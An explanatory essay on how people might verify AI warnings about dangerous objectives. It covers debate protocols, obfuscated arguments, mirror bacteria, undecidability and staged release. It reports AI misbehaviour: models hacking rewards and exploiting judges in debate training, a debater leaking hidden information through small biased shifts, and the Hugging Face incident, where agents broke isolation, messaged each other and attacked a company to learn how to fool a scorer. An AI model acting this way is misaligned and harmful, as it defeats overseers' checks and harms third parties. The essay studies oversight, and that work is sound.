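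Their guarantee is that correct answers earn higher payoffs on average over many questions, which is what training requires. The judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular question, so someone deciding whether to approve a particular objective would want more assurance about that one verdict.

An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found and corrected the error. They could do so because the proof was written out in full, but an obfuscated argument may be too long to write out that way.

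### Whether causal chains are stable

An argument is ρ-stable if, wherever it divides a claim into subclaims, the answer to the claim is at most ρ times as likely to be wrong as the least reliable subclaim answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

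The same definition gives these values for claims about danger:

| What is true | ρ |
|---|---|
| All q links of a causal chain hold | q |
| The chain fails at exactly one link | 1 |
| At least one of several routes leads to catastrophe | 1 |
| None of q groups of plans contains a dangerous one | q |

In the worst case for a chain that holds, the errors never coincide, so thirty links that are each wrong 1% of the time can make the chain wrong 30% of the time. Repeatedly halving the chain doesn't help. A chain of 1,024 links has ten levels of halving, each with a ρ of 2, so a useful training signal takes on the order of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, debates, which is about as much effort as checking every link. The protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, as with a large collection of studies.

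The protocol would therefore help little with a real causal chain as a whole, but it might help a lot with some of the links. For example, many separate air samples supported the claim that CFCs reach the stratosphere, and a few bad samples would not have overturned it. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they leave open whether a human judge can tell that the evidence is independent. Several independent routes to a catastrophe also make the top-level claim stable, but each route is still a chain in which every link must hold.

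Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. A dishonest prover does badly whether or not its argument is stable, while an honest prover with only unstable arguments may fail to win. Rejecting unstable arguments, like Leike's rule of discarding work that nobody can evaluate, stops being safe when the rejected argument is a true warning.

People could instead make the prover argue that the objective is harmless, and block the objective unless the prover succeeds. But the claim that no group of plans contains a dangerous one is also unstable when it is true, so this might block nearly every objective.

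### Barnes's doubts

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the paper's title was misleading. The July 2026 revision keeps the title, although its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

Barnes wrote that a judge could always avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that the hard part was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. She observed that the protocol's stability condition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

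Irving replied that the protocol required stable, compact arguments and a prover that could answer its own subclaims. The post had already included the caveat that nobody knew whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, who had commented on the paper before publication, expected the result to be significant news to most people who knew about the problem, and asked why Barnes was not more impressed.

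Barnes's doubts seem right for long causal chains. She was also unsure how serious a problem she had found. Her recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, and the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics. They might have done better by offering several independent lines of evidence instead of one long derivation.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if human judges were consistently wrong about some type of claim. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so it could steer the debate towards questions that people get wrong. Irving called this a big issue. For example, judges of danger claims might always rate extreme outcomes as improbable. The estimator must also know roughly what the prover knows. Irving acknowledged that a much stronger prover might make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against.

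### Honest debaters with other aims

Even when a debate reaches the right verdict, the debaters can choose which true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants people to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can win honestly while selecting evidence that points to poor maintenance. A finder could similarly give a correct warning about one objective and choose its evidence to make people favour another.

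Their mathematical model uses the 2024 form of debate. One AI reports a probability for each step of a long calculation, and the other can challenge any report that looks wrong. To reveal a hidden fact, the first AI moves every report slightly up or down, depending on that fact. When the calculation is not very sensitive to errors (a sensitivity of 1 on the paper's scale), the first AI can move each report by nearly 1/2,400 and still win about as often. It reveals more as the number of steps grows, but with shifts of that size, a substantial leak would take on the order of millions of steps.

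As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a run of reports that all lean the same way, even if each is acceptable alone. In their model, an honest debater with a true claim then wins at least 60% of the time, and a debater whose shifts are large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. A longer run exposes smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check. The proof of the leak assumes that the steps are uncertain, with probabilities between 1% and 99%, and that the hidden fact is not already obvious. The result covers only one type of signal, and the researchers didn't test whether language models would send it or whether people would notice it.

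### Questioning one AI from a saved state

Debate also assumes that one of the two AI systems argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for some calculations by using a single AI that the checker can return to an earlier state. The AI commits to a long record of a calculation, and the checker asks about one part of it. The checker then restores the saved state and asks about another part. The AI doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust its new answer to fit the earlier one.

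The calculation may depend on many small judgements by a person or another outside source. The AI supplies an answer for each judgement and proves that the final result follows from those answers. The checker then compares a random sample of the answers with the outside source's. This works if the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same even if a small share of the answers were wrong. If a wrong result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, a sample of 300 has at least a 95% chance of including a wrong answer.

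Guan and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier guessed the digit from six visible pixels, and the calculation took a majority vote over many such guesses. For the largest calculation, with about 67 million guesses, the checker consulted the classifier only about 76 times and took an eighth of the time that running the whole calculation would have taken. The AI's side of the procedure took about 60 times as long as running the calculation. For calculations with fewer than about seven million guesses, the checker saved no time.

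A majority vote is a favourable case for this method. If a catastrophe depends on 1,024 links and one broken link would prevent it, a single wrong answer can change the result, so the checker has to sample nearly all the links. Prover-estimator debate has much the same problem with unstable arguments. The method also fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset, and it requires people to express the claim as a fixed calculation beforehand. Few claims about an objective's effects in the world come in that form.

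### Debates between language models

Experiments with language models have mostly tested whether debate helps a weak judge, and several recent results are encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training models to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from a Google DeepMind team, compared debate training with training a single model to earn high marks from an AI judge. On maths problems, the single model's marks kept rising while its real accuracy peaked early and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem.

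Debate doesn't always prevent models from exploiting the judge. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (July 2026) reports that proposals became more accurate but models also exploited the judge. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* uses a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which a model produces several answers or arguments and keeps the one that scores best. With ten attempts, accuracy on programming, puzzle and formal maths tasks rose by 20 to 40%. Where models had learned to exploit the judge, more rounds of debate reduced the exploitation. Improving the critic along with the proposer made no measurable difference compared with keeping the critic fixed, so most of the benefit came from having a critic at all.

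The judge also has to be fairly capable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed. Debate did better on code, logic and maths, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. A human judging an argument about atmospheric chemistry might fall below the equivalent level, which nobody has measured.

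These tasks all have known answers, and a program can check many of them, so they provide little evidence about arguments whose errors nobody can find. In the closest test, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions that required reasoning over long texts. They designed the rewards to match the theory, but still found that the incentives went wrong. This is early evidence from one training setup, and a better setup might work.

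Irving wrote in his exchange with Barnes that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted judges with more training who would engage deeply with each question, and she wanted researchers to ask whether debate reached the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beat a baseline. Pfau suggested questions such as whether a certain textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the judge couldn't settle the question by looking for a mathematical mistake and would have to weigh arguments about which proof a textbook writer would naturally choose.

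## Claims that depend on technologies nobody has built

A danger claim can be short enough to read in a minute and still be very hard to check. Suppose a finder reports a deadlier version of Russell's catalyst, one that would restore the oceans' pH but use up most of the oxygen in the air rather than a quarter of it. This claim is too short to hide an error among hundreds of steps. But if nobody has ever made the catalyst, a checker can't look up what it does, and an opposing debater can only say that it doubts the catalyst exists.

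In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that nobody could check an AI plan powerful enough to be decisive. He writes that thirteenth-century people who saw the correct design of an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they don't know. Similarly, he argues, people could look at a superintelligent system's strategy and not see why it would work.

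Paul Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident about this. In his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. Confirming that quantum mechanics or general relativity explains the known phenomena is far easier than inventing either theory, and telling whether someone has built a good graphics chip or quantum computer is far easier than building one.

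In most of these examples the checker can experiment. Physicists had years of measurements to compare with quantum mechanics, and the owner of a chip can run programs on it. The thirteenth-century people could have felt the cold air within minutes if someone had given them a working machine and electricity. Christiano also expects that judging a chip's design and manufacturing process is easier than producing them, but says he has less first-hand experience of that. He extends the principle to philosophy and futurism, though he concedes there is less objective evidence there. Of his examples, futurism is the closest to a claim that an AI's goal is dangerous.

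Testing whether a technology works is also usually easier than testing whether it is harmful. Any driver in the 1960s could tell that a car's air conditioner cooled the car, but no test inside the car would have shown that its CFC refrigerant damaged the ozone layer.

How much a finder can make up for a missing experiment depends on whether the checker lacks a fact, lacks a concept, or doesn't know what to ask.

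### A missing fact

Sometimes a checker understands the question but doesn't know the answer. In 1985, the scientists assessing ozone loss didn't know how fast one reaction ran on stratospheric droplets. A finder could help by designing a small laboratory experiment and predicting the result. It could also derive some facts from established science. Chemists can calculate quite accurately how much energy a reaction releases, but their calculations of how fast a new catalyst would work are much less reliable.

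Even an honest finder can't measure something that doesn't exist, and reading more carefully doesn't help. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, gives the example of a medical paper claiming that a particular protein controls inflammation after skull surgery. He could look for manipulated statistics or clumsily invented data, but he couldn't tell from the paper alone whether its result is right.

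Other people's work sometimes provides evidence that such a claim lacked. Yudkowsky recalls in the MIRI essay that when he described an AI using nanotechnology to kill everyone, critics asked how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. He has heard this less often since the arrival of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. That removed one objection, but the nanotechnology he described still doesn't exist.

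### A missing concept

The thirteenth-century people have a harder problem, because a table of measurements would mean nothing to them without the idea that explains it. But Yudkowsky imagines showing them only the design, whereas a helpful engineer could also explain it. The engineer could begin with something familiar, such as the way a wet cloth cools the skin as it dries, then demonstrate that a liquid takes up heat when it evaporates, and that squeezing the vapour turns it back into liquid and releases the heat. An intelligent audience might follow the explanation in a few days.

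Yudkowsky had in mind an adversary, which would have no reason to provide these lessons. A finder that wants people to understand its warning would have a reason to provide them, as the engineer does. But some concepts depend on many others, and nobody knows how much teaching people would need to understand a future finder's concepts.

If teaching people to follow the argument would take too long, the finder can offer a prediction that they can test soon. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to test general relativity. Someone who couldn't follow Einstein's mathematics could still compare the measured shift in the stars' positions with his prediction, which was twice the Newtonian figure.

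Suppose a checker gives an unfamiliar theory a 10% chance of being right, and the theory predicts a result that would have a 5% chance of occurring if the theory were wrong. If the result occurs, the theory's chance of being right rises to 69%. A second independent success of the same kind raises it to 98%.

This works only if the finder couldn't have known the result some other way. In 1504 Christopher Columbus, stranded in Jamaica, used an almanac to predict a lunar eclipse and told the islanders it was a sign of God's anger. The eclipse happened as he predicted, but that wasn't evidence that God was angry. A very knowledgeable finder could similarly support a false theory with correct predictions it had derived from ordinary science. Even if the predictions did come from the theory, it may still be wrong about the disputed step. For example, a theory that correctly describes a small amount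 of a substance in a flask may fail for an ocean of it.

### Not knowing what to ask

Wentworth's main argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is about people who don't know what to look for. He writes that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, he would usually find it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For the same reason, he expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get work with important faults.

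One of his examples is also an air conditioner, the portable kind with a single hose, which he and Christiano once argued about. It blows some of the room's air outside as it cools, and warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. A modern buyer may understand refrigeration far better than anyone did in the thirteenth century and still not think to ask where the replacement air comes from.

Wentworth makes a related point in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. Someone may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years, but Jeff Bezos couldn't distinguish that person from the thousands who wrongly believe they know, even though he could pay for the answer.

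A commenter on the post about Christiano replied that buyers don't need the best possible product, only one that improves their lives, and that when he looks into popular products he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't appreciated. This is a fair argument about products, but it is less reassuring about an AI's objectives, where one overlooked fault could be fatal.

Another commenter observed that a reviewer who can't follow code can reject it or ask for an explanation, so the risky cases are those where the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something. Similarly, people who lack a concept usually know they are lost, but people who have asked the wrong questions may be satisfied with the answers.

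A danger claim partly solves Wentworth's problem because the checker then knows where to look. A buyer who has been told about the replacement air can test for it by holding a strip of paper near the gap under the door. His argument is stronger against an AI's assurance that an objective is safe than against its report of a particular danger. But the checker still has to know which objections could defeat the report. The finder can list some and a second finder can add more, but neither can prove that the list is complete. A proof may not help either. Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him, and says he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

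### A warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently had to judge a claim that mirror bacteria, which don't exist, could cause a catastrophe. Many molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth almost always uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and predators recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium.

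A 1992 letter to the journal *Science* warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks*, to a workshop on mirror life). The letter advised anyone who meant to create such life to consider the matter in detail first, but for a long time nobody did.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a February 2019 meeting in Virginia where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists tried to think of ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation and settled on mirror bacteria. The foundation then awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million in total (Congressional Research Service, 2025). John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room. Immunologists already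 knew facts that should have worried the group, but nobody at the meeting thought to ask for them.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, became worried about mirror cells after reading about them with funding from the charity Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them found a flaw in the concerns. A larger group then asked experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat.

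The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, reasoning that the immune system can make antibodies against any shape, including a mirror image. When he looked more closely, he saw that the stages before that, in which immune cells detect and seize an invader, also depend on handed molecules. His point about antibodies was true and he was well qualified to make it, so a checker who had consulted him for ten minutes would probably have dismissed the warning.

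In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues recommended in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article in *Science*. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and specialists in synthetic biology, immunology, human, animal and plant physiology, microbial ecology, evolution and biosecurity.

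Thirty-eight signatures don't show what most experts think, because anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign. The authors' change of mind is more telling. Most were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala had shared one of the 2019 grants.

The danger took one letter to state. Checking it has taken dozens of specialists several years, and they have not finished.

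### Which steps rest on evidence

Nobody can experiment on a mirror bacterium, but a checker can derive the first step of the argument that it would be dangerous. Mirror-image molecules follow almost exactly the same chemistry, so a mirror bacterium on its own, with suitable nutrients, would grow just as its ordinary counterpart does. The checker can then apply everything biologists know about that counterpart. That knowledge no longer carries over once the mirror bacterium interacts with ordinary life, and all the danger comes from those interactions.

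Adamala and colleagues are more confident about some steps than others:

| Step | Existing support | Their wording |
|---|---|---|
| A mirror bacterium could grow outside a laboratory | Some ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness | "plausible" |
| The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it | These viruses depend on handed molecules | "would be intrinsically resistant" |
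| It would evade many immune defences | Experiments on mirror proteins, but none on mirror cells | "likely" |
| Infections would kill their hosts | Inference from how bacteria behave when nothing stops them multiplying | "may be lethal" |
| It would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species | Comparison with invasive species | "cannot rule out" |

The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, a co-author, drew a similar distinction in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). He was completely certain that mirror bacteria would resist ordinary viruses, but he only predicted that they would entirely or almost entirely escape immune systems.

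The claim about human deaths depends most on the immune step, which is a large extrapolation from experiments on mirror proteins. In those experiments, the proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies. But a whole bacterium contains much besides protein, and it multiplies. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems respond to other mirror molecules, which wouldn't require creating a mirror organism. Such experiments could fill in some missing facts, but the only direct test of the complete claim would be to make the bacterium.

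### Who disagrees

Ting Zhu of Westlake University, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond what science can do today. He and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature and could prevent medical benefits. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doesn't expect mirror organisms soon and isn't sure they would be a threat if someone made them. He puts them at about "position 382" on his list of possible harms to humanity.

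The people who issued the warning agree that the technology is at least a decade away, and two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health. Whether anybody will build it is a separate question from what it would do, as with Russell's catalyst.

Other critics dispute a step in the argument, pointing out that certain carbohydrates already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even in disease-causing organisms, and that immune systems can recognise both. This is a better objection because it bears directly on immune escape. It shows that handedness alone doesn't hide a molecule from the immune system. But it doesn't show that an immune system would cope with a cell in which nearly everything was reversed. The critics are extrapolating from parts to the whole organism, as are the people they criticise.

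Esvelt told Ornes that nobody had meaningfully challenged the hypothesis, and that the main uncertainty was which mirror bacterium would have the worst consequences. That seems too confident, given what happened when a wider group of scientists discussed it.

### What official reviews concluded

The US National Academies held a two-day workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the warning. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussions and is not a consensus report. Participants noted that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. Their open questions included how quickly immune systems would respond, whether natural predators could attack mirror organisms, and whether such organisms could survive in natural environments. They also wanted a research agenda to narrow the disagreements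 between experts.

International bodies have been readier than governments to act on the warning. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concluded that mirror life "could plausibly result in catastrophic harm", and in March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before the technology becomes possible. In July, the RAND paper *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) observed that governments had not yet set out their own policies.

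These statements don't amount to several independent checks. WHO relies heavily on the Science article and its technical report. A separate RAND study took the experts' assessment as sufficient reason to start planning, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. If the article and technical report are wrong about immune systems, most of the later documents probably repeat the mistake. The workshop came closest to a fresh examination, and its participants didn't agree.

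Acting before the experts agree is still reasonable here. WHO sees few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, because chemists could make the useful mirror molecules in other ways. People would lose very little by not making mirror bacteria, even if the warning turned out to be false. With the same evidence, they would find it much harder to give up an objective they badly want.

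### The unknown catalyst

In the deadlier version of Russell's ocean story, a checker can test a good deal before reaching the step that depends on unknown technology. The mass balance ruled out nitric acid without anyone having to know whether the catalyst could exist. It makes sense to start with the steps that existing science covers, because a failure in one of them can make the unknown step irrelevant.

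Suppose the finder returns with a different reaction that passes the mass balance. The checker can next calculate whether it would run without a supply of energy. A reaction that needs outside energy would fail this test, and a catalyst wouldn't change that, because it can speed up a reaction but can't reverse its natural direction. Passing the test proves much less, since the nitric-acid reaction would pass even though it is far too slow to matter without a catalyst.

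If the finder supplies a recipe, a chemist could make a gram of the catalyst, seal it in a flask with air and seawater, and measure the oxygen, although making even a gram might be unwise. Without a recipe, the finder can only point to similar things that exist. For example, some soil bacteria have an enzyme that breaks apart nitrogen molecules at ordinary temperatures, so chemistry of this general kind is possible. The case for mirror bacteria has much stronger support, because ordinary bacteria are a working model of the mirror version. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala said she could list everything that would have to happen to build a mirror cell, which nobody could do for the catalyst.

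Chemists' failure to discover the catalyst so far may give the checker only weak evidence that it is impossible. Suppose the checker initially gives it a 10% chance of being possible, and thinks chemists would have had a one in five chance of discovering it by now if it were. Their failure then lowers the 10% only to about 8%. It also doesn't show that a much more capable system would fail.

The checker can still conclude that the plan would be lethal if a catalyst with the stated properties could exist. People could act on that conclusion without settling whether such a catalyst is possible. They could forbid the system to release any new catalyst into the sea, and they would lose little by doing so as long as adding alkaline minerals would also achieve the goal.

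## Consequences that appear only when the plan is run

A checker may know every relevant law of nature and have the whole plan in writing, yet still be unable to tell how it ends. The only way to learn the result may be to go through every step of the process. Small differences at the start may grow until they determine the outcome. Or people may react to the plan in ways that depend on what they believe about it.

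### Programs that no general method can judge

The firmest results showing that no shortcut exists concern computer programs. Wentworth's example of halting programs rests on a proof that Alan Turing gave in 1936. Suppose a program, H, could determine whether any given program halts. Someone could then write a program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of H's answer. If H answers that D halts, D runs for ever, and if H answers that D runs for ever, D halts. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

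In the early 1950s Henry Rice extended this to nearly everything people want to know about a program's behaviour. He proved that no general method can decide which programs have a given property, provided that the property depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have it and others don't. One such property is ever issuing an order to release Russell's catalyst. For any program P, someone could write another program that runs P with its outputs disconnected and then issues the order. The new program issues the order exactly when P halts, so a method that could always tell whether a program issues the order would also solve the halting problem.

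The two theorems rule out a single method that is right about every program, but they don't show that any particular program is hard to judge. A program that only prints one line, for example, clearly halts. A checker can also accept only code whose behaviour is easy to confirm, such as code with a fixed limit on every loop. The theorems put no limit on how long a program runs. If the question is only whether a program issues the order within its first billion steps, anyone can answer it by simulating those steps.

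Undecidability is a bigger obstacle to assurances of safety than to claims of danger. If a program issues the order at step 5,000, the finder can report that number, and the checker can confirm it by simulating 5,000 steps. If a program never issues the order, there may be no comparable evidence to check. A claim of danger becomes impractical to check only when there are too many steps to simulate.

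### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can get its result much faster than by carrying out its steps. Compound interest is reducible, because a formula shows that £100 at 3% grows to £438 in 50 years without 50 separate sums. Wolfram's standard irreducible example is Rule 30, which produces rows of black and white squares. Each square's colour depends on the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours. Nobody has found a much faster way to learn the colour of the middle square in the billionth row than to work through the earlier rows, though nobody has proved that there isn't one.

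Even so, some questions about Rule 30 are easy. If the first row has one black square, the pattern can't have spread more than 1,000 squares to either side after 1,000 rows, because only neighbouring squares affect each other. Nobody could trace every molecule in the ocean plan, but the mass balance for nitric acid showed that the plan would fail. A checker who can't predict which outcome will occur may still be able to rule out the catastrophic ones.

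### Differences that grow and people who react

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation using numbers from a printout, which had rounded the computer's six decimal places to three. The new run soon bore no resemblance to the old one. Errors multiply in a system like this. If they double every two days, making the measurements 1,000 times more precise extends a forecast by only about 20 days. Averages can still be predictable. Anyone can forecast that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on a particular day next July. It may therefore be possible to check a danger claim that depends on averages, even when a claim that depends on a particular storm can't be checked.

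People's reactions are harder to predict, because people can respond to the forecast itself. Drivers who hear that petrol will run short can cause the shortage by filling their tanks, while a forecast of an epidemic can lead people to stay at home, which prevents it. The effect of Rahwan's IVF machine on births would depend on whether people noticed the advertising and resented it, and on whether a regulator stepped in. To predict that effect, a world model would have to include what people know, and perhaps whether they had read the danger claim.

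A faster computer helps predict a process that has to be simulated step by step, and better measurements help a little when small differences grow into large ones. Neither helps much in predicting how people will respond to something they have never encountered.

### When nobody may run the plan

People who doubt that a scoring exploit works can run it in a test environment, discard the result and start again. They can't test a plan that uses up the oxygen in the air this way, because they would learn of the harm too late to prevent it. One safe run also proves little. If a plan has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each time, the first run has a 99% chance of going well.

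Leike raises the same difficulty for software in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, where he asks whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it when the evaluator isn't allowed to run it. People who suspect that an AI's code contains a trojan, or something that would let the AI break out of its test environment, can't run it until they have reviewed it carefully. He suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw, and he takes Rice's theorem as a hint that the defender has no advantage.

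The theorem supports this only weakly, since a reviewer can refuse code that is hard to follow. Leike makes a stronger, practical point that a reviewer has to notice every harmful line, while an adversary needs to hide only one. If rewriting the code really is easier than reviewing it, the usual asymmetry between generation and verification is reversed in this case.

His suggestion can also be adapted to objectives. People who can't judge an AI's plan for the oceans could instead carry out one of their own whose effects they understand better, such as adding alkaline minerals. But they would lose the benefit of whatever the AI knew that they didn't, which may have been their reason for using it.

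### Simulations and what a proof can confirm

A simulation runs the plan in a world model instead of the real world. When small differences could change the outcome, the checker can run the simulation many times from slightly different starting points and count how often the catastrophe happens. When there is no faster way to predict the outcome, the simulation has to go through every step, but the checker can trust the result without repeating the work.

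A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows how this is possible. Suppose a computer multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and reports the product C. The ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications. To check C, someone picks a random column r of 10,000 zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 300 million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two sides agree at most half the time. Twenty repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to less than one in a million and still take under 1% as many multiplications as the ordinary method.

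Cryptographers have developed proof systems, usable for computations in general, that let whoever runs a simulation produce a short proof of its result. The checker can confirm the proof in a tiny fraction of the time the simulation took, but producing it usually takes much longer than running the simulation.

Such a proof confirms that the computer followed the simulation's code, but not that the code describes the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a program-testing tool with about a million users, makes this objection to a proposal called guaranteed safe AI. The proposal combines a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within the model. The speaker argues that somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly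 what could go wrong and why.

One proposal he criticizes would require DNA-synthesis machines to prove that each sequence they produce is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what all the DNA in a human body does. His criticism applies most strongly to proofs of safety in general. A proof about one danger claim is less demanding, because its world model has to be accurate only for the steps in that claim. However, the ozone chemists discovered that a reaction outside the claim can change its result.

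### Small trials and staged release

A small trial tests a plan in the real world instead of in a model, and people can usually undo the damage if it goes wrong. But the trial is informative only if the large version behaves like the small one. Every handful of damp hay that someone tests will stay cool, but a large stack can catch fire by itself. Bacteria produce heat throughout the hay, and the heat escapes only through the surface. A stack twice as wide, long and high produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface.

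Staged release means starting with a small amount and increasing it as long as nothing goes wrong. It is less useful when harm is delayed. Suppose an operator releases one tonne of a chemical in the first year and doubles the amount each year, and harm appears five years after each release. When the harm from the first tonne appears, the operator is releasing 32 tonnes a year and has released 63 in total, most of which has yet to do its damage. CFCs were worse in this respect, because they go on destroying ozone for decades after people stop releasing them.

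Staged release also depends on people recognising early warnings, and in 2026 OpenAI had several that it didn't act on.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. Each AI agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation began to exchange messages, and many then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

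OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had written. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many could already produce the flags by cheating, but they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found the flags in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

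They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version differed from the published one and checked only the flag, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

This makes the danger in the incident hard to find by inspecting the objective. A checker who read OpenAI's actual scoring code would have seen that the flag was enough, and would have had no reason to expect agents that already had it to do anything more. A finder that looked for higher-scoring plans would have passed over the attack for the same reason. To predict the attack, the finder would have needed to know that the agents misunderstood the scoring, because their beliefs about it came from a document describing a different scorer.

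A trial with one agent probably wouldn't have revealed it either. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

In late May, a team at OpenAI had already noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. This was in effect a small trial that revealed the problem, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings and failed to act on others.

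Before the incident, a finder might have predicted that persistent agents with impossible tasks would look for help outside the test. A checker could have tested that prediction easily by giving agents impossible tasks in a setting with no real targets. But inspection alone could not have revealed the agents' mistaken beliefs about the scorer, which determined where they went.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

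When trials are too small to be informative and a full run is too dangerous, a checker can try to bound the worst case. This could show that the outcome can't be catastrophic even if the checker can't predict what it will be. For example, it may be impossible to predict where the water from a leaking 1,000-litre tank will go, but it can't cover more than 100 square metres to a depth of one centimetre.

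Physicists on the American atomic bomb project needed such a bound. A nuclear explosion greatly heats the surrounding air, and very hot atomic nuclei can fuse and release more energy. If the air gained more energy from fusion than it lost, each heated region might ignite the next until the whole atmosphere had burned. Before the first test in July 1945, the physicists had concluded that this wouldn't happen. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, still described the concern as "very well taken" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists the following March (Bethe, 1946).

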